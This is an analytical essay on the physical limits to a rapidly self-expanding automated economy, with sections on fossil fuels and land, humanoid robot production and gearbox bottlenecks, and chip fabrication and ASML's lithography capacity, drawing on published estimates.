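The perovskite contains caesium and iodine, and reserves of both would run out after about two doublings of today's energy supply. Seawater contains far more iodine, but extracting it would cost more. More caesium would be harder to find, but Binder thinks a perovskite without it should be possible. Silicon panels need neither element, so the loop could use them instead, but it would grow more slowly.

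Binder expects copper to become a limit only once panels cover most of the land. That is optimistic, because identified deposits hold only enough copper for panels on less than a third of the land. Covering nearly all of it would also require the copper in undiscovered deposits.

### Oil, gas and coal

An economy might burn a lot of fuel while building a solar loop, even though the finished loop would burn none, because the economy could double more than twice as fast with the present energy mix as with today's solar panels.

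Oil would run out before the economy reached five times its present size. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into building today's factories, roads and equipment. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during construction. A fivefold economy would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size.

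One reader pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and gas. Binder agrees substitutes are plentiful and says the limit applies only to present methods. The plastic in Binder's solar film also needs carbon, but enough film to cover all the land would use only about 2% of the carbon in fossil reserves.

Coal is different because there is so much of it. More than 10,000 billion tonnes are recoverable, and people have used about 400 billion. Mines would have to go deeper, which would raise costs, but the climate is the tighter limit. Burning a tenth of the remaining coal would use more than twice as much as people have burned so far.

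### Land and living things

Covering all land with Binder's panels would supply about 330 times as much energy as the world uses now. That is between eight and nine doublings, which would take about 12 years at the 17-month pace of today's panels. At the 16-day pace that Binder gives as an upper bound, it would take less than five months.

Waste heat also limits some energy sources. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants would warm the Earth by about 25°C if they produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches it. Solar panels largely avoid this problem, since most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

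Solar panels would displace much of the life on land long before they covered it. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, makes this the main reason to build self-expanding industry in space. Metzger accepts that starting on Earth would be easier and cheaper, but argues that industry here could not grow a thousandfold, or even tenfold, without great harm to ecosystems, whereas the Moon and asteroids offer "real estate that biology does not need". Factories on Earth could eventually move underground, but the industry would do terrible damage before it grew large enough to move them, and its solar collectors would have to stay on the surface.

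Metzger's claim about the thousandfold increase is well supported, since that increase would take three times as much energy as panels on all the Earth's land could supply. The claim about tenfold growth is a judgment that Metzger doesn't back with a calculation. By Binder's figures, supplying ten times today's energy would take panels on about 3% of the land, and much of that area could be desert. Mines might do more harm than the panels, since copper ore at a grade of 0.15% leaves more than three times as much waste rock per tonne of metal as today's ore.

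The usual reply is that these limits are too high to matter at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to continue up to "a very high plateau", and Binder argued in an interview with Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. This is a good reply to the claim that material shortages would stop the loop from starting, but a weaker one to Metzger, because exponential growth leaves little time between the first serious damage and the last. At one doubling a year, an industry whose panels covered 3% of the land would need nearly all of it five years later.

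## Robot production: costs, supply chains and past growth rates

Mines and land would allow several doublings, so the early pace of a closed loop depends largely on how fast factories can make robots. This is separate from how fast a robot earns back its price. A robot that did so in six weeks would still be scarce if the world could make only half a million a year.

### How fast a robot repays its price

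Binder's $30,000 robot would save its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if it replaced labour at $30 an hour around the clock. The price is believable, since the Chinese maker Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. The assumptions that the robot would match a person's work and never stop are less believable. The table adds the factors this calculation omits, one at a time.

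| Cumulative assumptions | Saving per working hour | Hours worked per day | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | $30 | 24 | 6 weeks |
| Robot works at half a person's pace | $15 | 24 | 12 weeks |
| One human supervisor for every three robots | $5 | 24 | 8 months |
| Repairs and charging take half the day | $5 | 12 | 16 months |
| Wages fall by a third | $3.33 | 12 | 25 months |

The halved pace comes from experience, and the other figures are invented to show how modest losses compound. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, the founder of the robot maker UBTech said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". The resulting payback time is still close to the industry's goal. In humanoid.guide's *Machina 2026*, a set of notes from a trade conference, Boston Dynamics puts the payback at two years or less.

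The economics look worse in China, where labour is cheaper. MERICS gives an average price of 300,000–500,000 yuan (about $45,000–75,000) per robot. A robot that replaced one worker earning 80,000 yuan a year would take roughly four to six years to pay for itself, even if it worked as fast as a person.

Poor dexterity can prevent a robot from doing a job at all, and then even a low price saves nothing. MERICS reports that Chinese humanoids struggle to assemble cables or insert small parts. Many impressive demonstrations also follow a script or depend on a remote operator, who must still be paid.

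The six-week payback period would also lengthen as robots became plentiful. If a robot lasts five years, its purchase price comes to about 70 cents an hour, and competition would push the price of robot labour toward that amount plus power and repairs. Payback would then approach the robot's whole working life, even though it did as much work as before. The six-week figure is therefore an estimate of the profit on the first capable robots. That profit gives investors a strong reason to build more, but it doesn't show how soon they could.

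### Output through late 2026

The most detailed study of growth in robot production, Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
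| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The simple mean of the five doubling times is about three years. Robotic arms, a mature product for car and electronics plants, raise it considerably, and without them the mean is just under two years. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a few hundred machines that customers bought mainly for research and publicity. They consider four-legged robots a better guide, since people buy those for inspection and security work.

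Humanoid output has grown almost as fast since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's next count, of over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of seven months.

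Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists conflicting first-half totals of 19,100 worldwide and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), while another count was 16,000.

Few of the new robots do factory work. In the first half of 2026, 13% (about 2,900 robots) went to manufacturing and more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The figures presumably differ because "commercial" could include entertainment.

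Market forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) predicts 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which would mean a doubling about every 14 months from now. Such forecasts have recently been too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 in all of 2026, but makers there had probably passed that by September.

### What a sudden surge in demand could do

All this describes demand for robots that are not yet very useful. To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful, Denain and Rivière look at products that governments urgently wanted more of. The table shows how many times larger each year's output was than the previous year's, before and after demand jumped.

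| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

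One estimate, based on the most comparable cases, is that a shock would multiply the annual growth factor of robot output by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now grows 2.3-fold a year, so it would grow 3.2-fold to 5-fold, doubling every five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, the doubling time would fall to 10–16 months.

The ratio may not be the right thing to carry over to robots. Synthetic rubber grew fastest after the shock partly because almost no industry existed before it, and capable humanoids would be in a similar position. A forum commenter on Benjamin Todd's essay *How quickly could robots scale up* recalls that warplane output rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then doubled yearly, and guesses that humanoid output could grow tenfold a year. Wartime production also grew quickly partly because governments could order car makers to build tanks,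 and they may not do the same for robots.

Building new factories causes an initial delay. Denain and Rivière assume that a robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant could be converted in six to ten months.

One estimate is that making ten million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet of factory, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It assumes the output per square foot that Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon would reach at 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. The factory now makes 150 to 500 a year, at most a twelfth of that. Car plants do reach the assumed output per square foot, so the estimate is reasonable for a mature industry but optimistic for a first wave of factories. The staffing estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 workers is optimistic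 in the same way. At the number of workers per square foot that Agility plans, the factories would need nearly 800,000, which would still be a small workforce by the standards of the car industry.

### The gearboxes in the joints

Robot production also depends on the supply of parts. For each part, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output by the number in one humanoid to estimate how many humanoids that output could supply. Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings are so plentiful that they hardly limit production, but other parts are much scarcer.

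| Part | Humanoids a year if they got the whole world supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,500,000 |

A reducer is the gearbox between a motor and a joint. Joints need one because small motors are powerful only when they spin fast, and a joint such as an elbow has to move slowly and with force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiplies the twisting force nearly a hundredfold.

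The strain-wave type does this with three parts. A rigid steel ring has teeth on its inside. A thin, flexible steel cup with slightly fewer teeth on its outside sits within the ring, and an oval plug inside the cup presses the cup's teeth into the ring's at two opposite points. As the motor spins the plug, those two points travel around the ring. If the ring has 202 teeth and the cup 200, the cup turns backward by two teeth for every turn of the plug, which gives the ratio of 100 to 1. Planetary reducers get their ratio from small gears that circle a central one, and cycloidal reducers get theirs from a lobed disc that rolls around inside a ring of pins.

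The cup is the difficult part to make. A manufacturer machines it from alloy steel until the wall is a fraction of a millimetre thick, cuts the teeth, and hardens the steel with heat, which tends to warp anything so thin. In use, a plug turning at 3,000 revolutions a minute bends the wall 6,000 times a minute, so a tiny flaw can grow into a crack. Slack in the teeth also makes the robot less precise, since a sixtieth of a degree at the shoulder moves a hand 70 centimetres away by 0.2 millimetres. A new supplier therefore needs precise gear-cutting and grinding machines, people who know how the steel behaves, and long endurance tests before a robot maker will trust the product.

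Supply is growing, mostly in China. According to The Body Problem, a robotics newsletter, the Chinese firm Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of the country's strain-wave market since 2018. Another newcomer, Han's Motion, made over 80,000 reducers in 2023, enough for fewer than 7,000 robots at the 12 strain-wave reducers per humanoid that Denain and Rivière's figures imply.

The cap of 500,000 humanoids a year is about eight times the annual rate of production in late 2026. If production keeps growing at its current pace, it would reach the cap in less than two years. The cap is too high in one respect, since it assumes that no reducers go to industrial arms. Designers can also get around it to some extent. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (humanoid.guide, 2026) describes legs with simple gearing of 5 to 1 or 10 to 1, and hands in which motors in the forearm move the fingers through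 tendons. If all three kinds of reducer were interchangeable, present supply would be enough for about 770,000 robots.

Elaborate hands, by contrast, would lower the cap. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. If all the extra reducers were strain-wave gears, the cap would fall to about 210,000. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says demand for robot parts is "nearly impossible" to estimate because there is no standard list of parts and the supply data are poor. The 500,000 figure is best read as a rough indication of the industry's current size.

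Denain and Rivière expect the cap to rise. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, far looser than those of chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Under present plans, reducer output would double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A surge in demand might raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

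### Magnets, screws and the machines behind them

Compact, powerful motors depend on permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of these metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium used in heat-resistant magnets.

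On a call with investors that spring, Musk acknowledged that the controls were limiting production of Optimus, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. China announced much wider controls in October 2025 and then suspended them. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports, but the April licences remain in force. The suspended rules also cover some equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, which other countries would want if they tried to build their own refineries.

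China is not self-sufficient either. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK make 90% of the special ball screws that position robots precisely, according to MERICS, and Chinese humanoid makers rely on processors from the American firm Nvidia. American robot makers are in a weaker position. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and parts labeled American depend heavily on Chinese components and materials. No country can currently make robots without imported parts or materials, let alone the machines that make them.

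Robots alone can't close the loop because making them also takes machine tools. A robot needs reducers, a reducer factory needs grinding machines, and a grinding machine needs ball screws, bearings and electronic controls. The Body Problem notes that two Japanese firms and one German firm still hold 69% of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools. All of this equipment also depends on mines, steel mills and chip plants. Extra robots could keep a grinding machine running through nights and weekends, but once it ran all week, more robots wouldn't raise output until someone built another grinding machine.

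### When robots build the robots

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that people run the factories. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought assume the opposite and estimate in two ways that the first doubling would take about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value had been new factories, they would have matched their existing capital in about two years. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time would be 0.693 times that, or 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could make factories productive enough to cut this by a factor of two to four, though building quickly would cost extra. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

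The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker support than it looks because both estimates use the same method, dividing American output by American capital. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting it. Much of the value in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation also comes from food, medicine and fuel, and the factories that make these goods can't make equipment for new factories.

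The other method starts from the time a robot takes to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six labourers, each earning $40,000 a year, pays for itself in five months. But its price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner might write off over ten years. If the robot population has to double in one year, the price of that year's robots must cover the whole cost of the new factories, so this part of the price rises tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years to account for this and for construction time. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace paid engineers and managers. They trust this method less. Their appendix is also more cautious than their main text, and ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

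They expect doublings to speed up as makers gain experience. In most industries they looked at, costs halve after output has doubled somewhere between one and ten times, and they guess one to five for robots. They assume that halving the cost doubles the growth rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings. Three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The total time is

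$$3 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 6 \text{ years}$$

however many doublings follow. Something would have to break the pattern before then. Davidson and Hadshar's own extrapolation to the largest robot population that sunlight could support gives doubling times from a few days down to less than a second, depending on the experience curve.

The argument is weak where it infers faster production from lower costs. Cheaper concrete doesn't set any faster, and a reducer needs its endurance test whatever its price. Every kind of equipment in the loop would have to improve together, because the slowest one limits the speed of the whole loop. Davidson and Hadshar call this a big uncertainty.

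Animal reproduction offers one check on the upper limit of growth rates. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day and rats in about six weeks, so physics allows complex things with brains to reproduce that fast. But laboratory flies and well-fed rats have very low closure, since something else has already made their food. Duckweed would be a fairer comparison because it lives on sunlight, air and dissolved minerals and doubles within days, though it produces only copies of itself. Animal growth rates are therefore little guide to how fast an industrial system could grow when it also has to make parts such as ball screws.

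### Where the estimates clash

The disagreement is about more than speed. Denain and Rivière think humanoid production could plausibly grow from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 5 or 10 million a year three years later. Output would have to double every six to eight months, which is faster than Davidson and Hadshar's one year, even though this growth doesn't involve robots building robots.

Humanoid robot output can grow quickly while the rest of industry barely grows, because humanoids are still made in such small quantities. Their makers can take over car plants, hire workers and outbid other customers for motors and steel. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the whole array of machines could copy itself once there were no other industries left to draw on.

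Todd's forecast conflicts with Denain and Rivière's mainly over parts. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd argues that converted car factories could take production to a billion robots within five years, though it might take much longer. If that means a billion a year, it would require about 2,000 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, while the top of Denain and Rivière's range is a 30-fold increase. Car makers cut gears for transmissions, so conversion might help with planetary reducers, but it would help less with strain-wave gears or magnets. Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up production two to ten times compared with past cases, while Denain and Rivière assume no such help.

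Someone who expects AI to solve each shortage within months will find the reducer cap unimportant. By contrast, a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Starting from 100,000 robots, the total would have to double every 9 to 24 months, which is fairly close to Davidson and Hadshar's pace. The speaker disagrees with them more about when this growth will begin, because the speaker thinks today's humanoids are nowhere near good enough.

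Shipment figures can't yet show whether the loop is closing. If humanoid output doubled every seven months, it would take more than four years to reach ten million a year, and for most of that time it could keep growing by drawing on other industries' manufacturing capacity. A better sign would be faster growth in the output of grinding machines, magnets and ball screws, with robots making them.

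## Chip fabrication and the machines it depends on

The layers of an advanced chip have to line up to within about three nanometres, roughly a thousand times finer than the few micrometres to which the parts of a robot's gearbox have to fit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest layers. A loop that supplied its own processors would have to reproduce ASML and its suppliers as well as the fabs.

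### From quartz to a finished processor

Chips start as quartz, which is silicon bound to oxygen. An electric furnace heats it with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves fairly pure silicon. Refiners react this with hydrogen chloride, distil the resulting liquid, and turn it back into solid silicon with roughly one impurity atom in a billion. Solar cells use silicon refined in a similar way but tolerate more impurities, so a loop that makes silicon panels can already do most of this refining.

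A crystal grower then melts the silicon, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls out a single large crystal. The process also needs a crucible made of quartz so pure that it doesn't contaminate the melt. Saws cut the crystal into wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and polishing makes them almost perfectly flat.

A fab builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. The table follows the cycle described in the *Strategic report* from ASML's 2025 annual report and adds the main special inputs.

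| Step | What happens | Special inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | A thin film forms on the wafer | Vacuum chambers, very pure gases |
| Coating | A light-sensitive layer covers the film | Photoresist |
| Lithography | Light projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist | Masks, precision optics |
| Baking and developing | Heat and chemicals fix the pattern | Developer chemicals |
| Etching | Reactive gases eat away the unprotected film | Fluorine and chlorine gases, vacuum chambers |
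| Ion implantation, on some layers | Charged atoms change how the silicon conducts | Boron, phosphorus or arsenic |
| Photoresist removal | Chemicals strip off what remains | Solvents, ultrapure water |

A mask is a master copy of one layer's pattern. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in a 2026 podcast interview that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through lithography about 70 times. (Names like "3-nanometre" now label a generation of manufacturing, or node, and don't measure any part of the chip.) ASML puts the time from blank wafer to finished chips at up to six months.

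Each step in chip fabrication has to work almost every time. If a process had 1,000 steps and each spoiled one chip in 1,000, only about 37% of the chips would survive. A closed loop with the right equipment might therefore still fail to make chips. It would also need the settings for every machine and the measurements that show when a machine has drifted.

Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and mounts them. An AI processor sits beside stacks of memory chips, which come from separate fabs, on a base with dense wiring between them. Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's new Rubin processors needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of memory. Memory accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk calls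 memory his biggest concern and sees a clearer path to making processors.

### Why the fab is the easier half

A large advanced fab draws roughly 100 megawatts or more around the clock and uses millions of litres of water a day. A solar loop could supply 100 megawatts from 2.5 square kilometres of plastic solar film, at the 40 watts per square metre that Binder expects. The fab would also have ordinary costs for reliable energy storage, since a power cut can ruin the wafers in process, and, in a desert, for purifying and reusing most of its water.

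Time is a bigger problem. Patel estimates that building a fab takes two to three years, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. The fab then needs machines that few companies know how to make. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate deposition and etching, and the American firm KLA leads in inspection. Only ASML makes leading-edge lithography machines, and it has 5,100 suppliers of its own. Patel thinks the number passes 10,000 when the suppliers' suppliers are included.

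Many of those suppliers depend in turn on the rest of the loop. Chipmaking machines contain chips, as well as motors with the rare-earth magnets that robots also need. ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on those magnets in early 2024. The quantities are small, since ASML makes only dozens of its most advanced machines a year. Closing the loop is hard because it requires learning to make so many different things, each to an extreme standard and in tiny volumes.

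China is the closest existing test of whether a large industrial economy can build its own chipmaking machines. It has a huge manufacturing base, plenty of engineers and a strong motive, since export controls keep it from buying the most advanced machines. Yet Patel says all its production at 7 and 14 nanometres still relies on ASML's older models. By 2030, he expects China to make those older models without foreign parts and to have a few working machines of the most advanced kind. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. Musk also says China's chip output is limited because "they have not replicated ASML."

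### The machine that prints the finest layers

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print depends on its light and optics. ASML gives the rule as

$$\text{CD} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where CD is the feature size, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and $k_1$ depends on the process. The best machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. If $k_1$ is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which brings the figure down to 12 nanometres with the standard "low-NA" optics (0.33) and 7 with the newer "high-NA" optics (0.55). A fab can still make finer patterns with DUV by building each layer from several exposures, but this takes more steps and leaves more room for error.

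EUV light is hard to produce. In the machine, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Patel recalls that each machine has about 18 mirrors, each with many extremely thin coatings, and that a slight flaw in a coating or a mirror's curve would spoil the image.

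The light bounces off the mask, and the mirrors shrink the pattern onto the wafer. Each exposure covers 26 by 33 millimetres, so covering a wafer takes dozens of them. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at up to nine times the force of gravity, and must stay aligned to within nanometres.

An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, and ASML's plant in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask. The wafer stage comes from Europe, as do the optics, which only the German company Carl Zeiss SMT supplies. ASML acknowledges that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can build. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on these optics. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it and reassembles it in the customer's fab, a process that takes many months.

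ASML's EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company shipped 48 of them, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand* (2026), which averages about €240 million each. To make leading-edge chips, Musk's planned chip plant, Terafab, would have to buy these machines from ASML like everyone else.

### How fast ASML can make more

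ASML has raised its production plans several times in 2026. In April, it aimed to make at least 60 low-NA EUV machines during the year (ASML, 2026). By July, it expected to make about 65 and planned to add 30% more capacity for 2027 (ASML, 2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* reports that a further 30% increase is possible in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026).

The table shows how these plans would change the number of machines in use. It starts from the middle of Patel's estimate of 250 to 300 at the beginning of 2026, leaves out the few high-NA machines after 2025 and assumes that no machines are retired. The last assumption is reasonable because ASML finds that about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the last 30 years are still running.

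| Year | EUV machines made | In use at year-end | Growth in number in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | 275 | – |
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 (possible) | 110 | 535 | 26% |

At this pace the fleet doubles about every three years. New machines are also getting faster. ASML rates its current low-NA model at 220 wafers an hour, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives 260 for the next version and about 330 by 2031. The throughput of new machines would then rise roughly 7% a year, and ASML can upgrade some older machines in place. Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) reports €3.3 billion in service and upgrade sales for the third quarter of 2026.

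ASML's customers wait more than a year for a machine. The company ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, about 14 months of sales at that year's rate. Most of the orders it took in the last quarter were for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Nordqvist reports that some customers now want to order for 2029 and 2030.

In early 2026 ASML was confident that it had "plenty of time" to meet 2027 demand. By October it expected to fall short in both 2027 and 2028, as Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reports, and was looking for ways to expand further. Still, supply has responded faster than some experts expected. Patel had forecast that even very aggressive expansion would raise output to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. ASML could now pass that in 2028, and Webull's *ASML Holding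 Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) indicates that it can expand within its existing clean rooms. The next increases may be harder, because adding clean rooms takes years, unlike adding shifts.

### Would chips hold back the rest of the loop?

A commenter on the first part of Binder's study suggested that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips might be the main bottleneck to doubling everything else, and that doing it every year with current technology could be tricky. The commenter still thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that expanding the industry could compensate for longer lead times.

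Binder is right that EUV machines account for a small share of the cost of a data centre. Patel estimates that making the chips for one gigawatt of data centres takes about two million passes through an EUV machine. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so about three and a half machines could make the chips in a year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centres cost about $50 billion. If the machines became ten times as expensive, the data centres would cost only about a fifth more.

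(Patel's 75 wafers an hour is about a third of ASML's rated 220. The rating presumably assumes a brighter, shorter exposure than fabs use for their finest layers, and the fleet includes older machines. If every machine reached the rated speed, a gigawatt would need fewer than 1.2 of them.)

But the commenter questioned whether money could speed up such a complex industry. Binder's answer about lead times works for an economy that is already growing steadily. If output doubles every year and a fab takes two and a half years to build, the fabs under construction must have about 4.7 times the capacity of those in operation (2^2.5 − 1). An economy could support this, because data centres account for only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix.

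However, nobody has started building those extra fabs or the optics plants needed to equip them. Even if ASML doubled its output every year from 2027, the number of EUV machines in use would grow by only 38% in the first year, because the existing fleet is five times as large as a year's production. Growth would reach 55% in the second year and 83% in the fourth. Binder's reply concerned an economy already organised for growth, and the fourth part of the study accepts that chips could be a tighter constraint than energy.

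#### When the limit would start to matter

Whether the loop needs more chips than the world can make depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's server draws 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers, so a gigawatt of such servers would replace about 11 million. Rubin processors do more per watt, so the number could be higher. Patel expects about 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The table shows how many workers those chips could replace.

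| Computing per worker, relative to Binder's estimate | Workers replaced per gigawatt | Workers replaced by one year's output (200 gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 11 million | 2.2 billion |
| 10 times | 1.1 million | 220 million |
| 100 times | 110,000 | 22 million |

On Binder's figure, one year's chips could replace a large part of the world's workforce, and lithography would hardly slow the first few doublings. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's range, a year's chips would replace fewer people than work in American manufacturing and construction combined. The dispute about chips is therefore partly about how efficient AI will be.

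Exponential growth would bring the limit closer in either case. Suppose the loop starts by using 10% of the world's AI chips each year, and its needs double annually while chip production grows by 30%. Its share would rise by 54% a year and reach 100% after a little over five years. This fits another of the commenter's suggestions, that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than the first.

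#### What past growth can show

The chip industry has never grown nearly as fast as Binder's model requires. According to ASML, the market grew by an average of 7% a year between 2014 and 2024, a rate that doubles it every ten years. ASML expects global capacity to increase by 780,000 wafers per month each year until 2030. That growth is linear rather than exponential, and existing capacity is many times larger than each year's addition.

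This record reflects what the industry chose to build as well as what it could build. Chipmakers have been through repeated gluts, and many would rather have too little capacity than own idle fabs. Memory makers added little capacity after their market slumped in 2023, and by the end of 2025 memory prices had reached their highest level in at least a decade. Patel describes caution building up along the supply chain, as each supplier plans for somewhat less demand than its customer expects. In Binder's economy, owners reinvest everything they can, so much of this caution would disappear.

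Full automation would also remove one of the main obstacles that Patel and ASML describe, the shortage of skilled people. ASML reports that engineers with the right skills are scarce and take longer to train as its products become more complex. An AI system that learned to correct the shape of a mirror could be copied to 100 workshops the next day, but the workshops would still have to be built, and each mirror would still have to be polished, coated and measured. An automated industry should therefore grow faster than the industry has in recent decades, but that is no reason to expect these physical steps to take weeks instead of years.

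Musk, by contrast, argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint that chip output is growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China is nearly flat, so companies will struggle to power the chips they buy. Patel thinks that power stations and data centres are much simpler to expand than fabs, and expects chips to be the tighter limit again by 2028 or 2029. Patel's view is more relevant to the solar loop, because the loop would build its own power supply as it grew.

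### Using older chips

One commenter on Binder's study pointed out that a limit on EUV machines need not limit all chip production. Fabs made 7-nanometre processors before EUV was in wide use, and China still makes them with DUV machines.

A rough estimate of how many more wafers an older process would need comes from comparing Rubin with Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Patel puts Rubin at about 5,000 trillion. A Rubin processor contains two large pieces of silicon and an A100 contains one of similar size, so Rubin does about eight times as much per piece. Replacing the 55,000 3-nanometre wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips would therefore take about 440,000 wafers at 7 nanometres.

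The total rises by less than that, because the memory stays the same:

| Wafers for the same computing | Rubin | 7-nanometre processors |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | 55,000 | 440,000 |
| Supporting chips (5-nanometre) | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Memory | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| **Total** | 231,000 | 616,000 |

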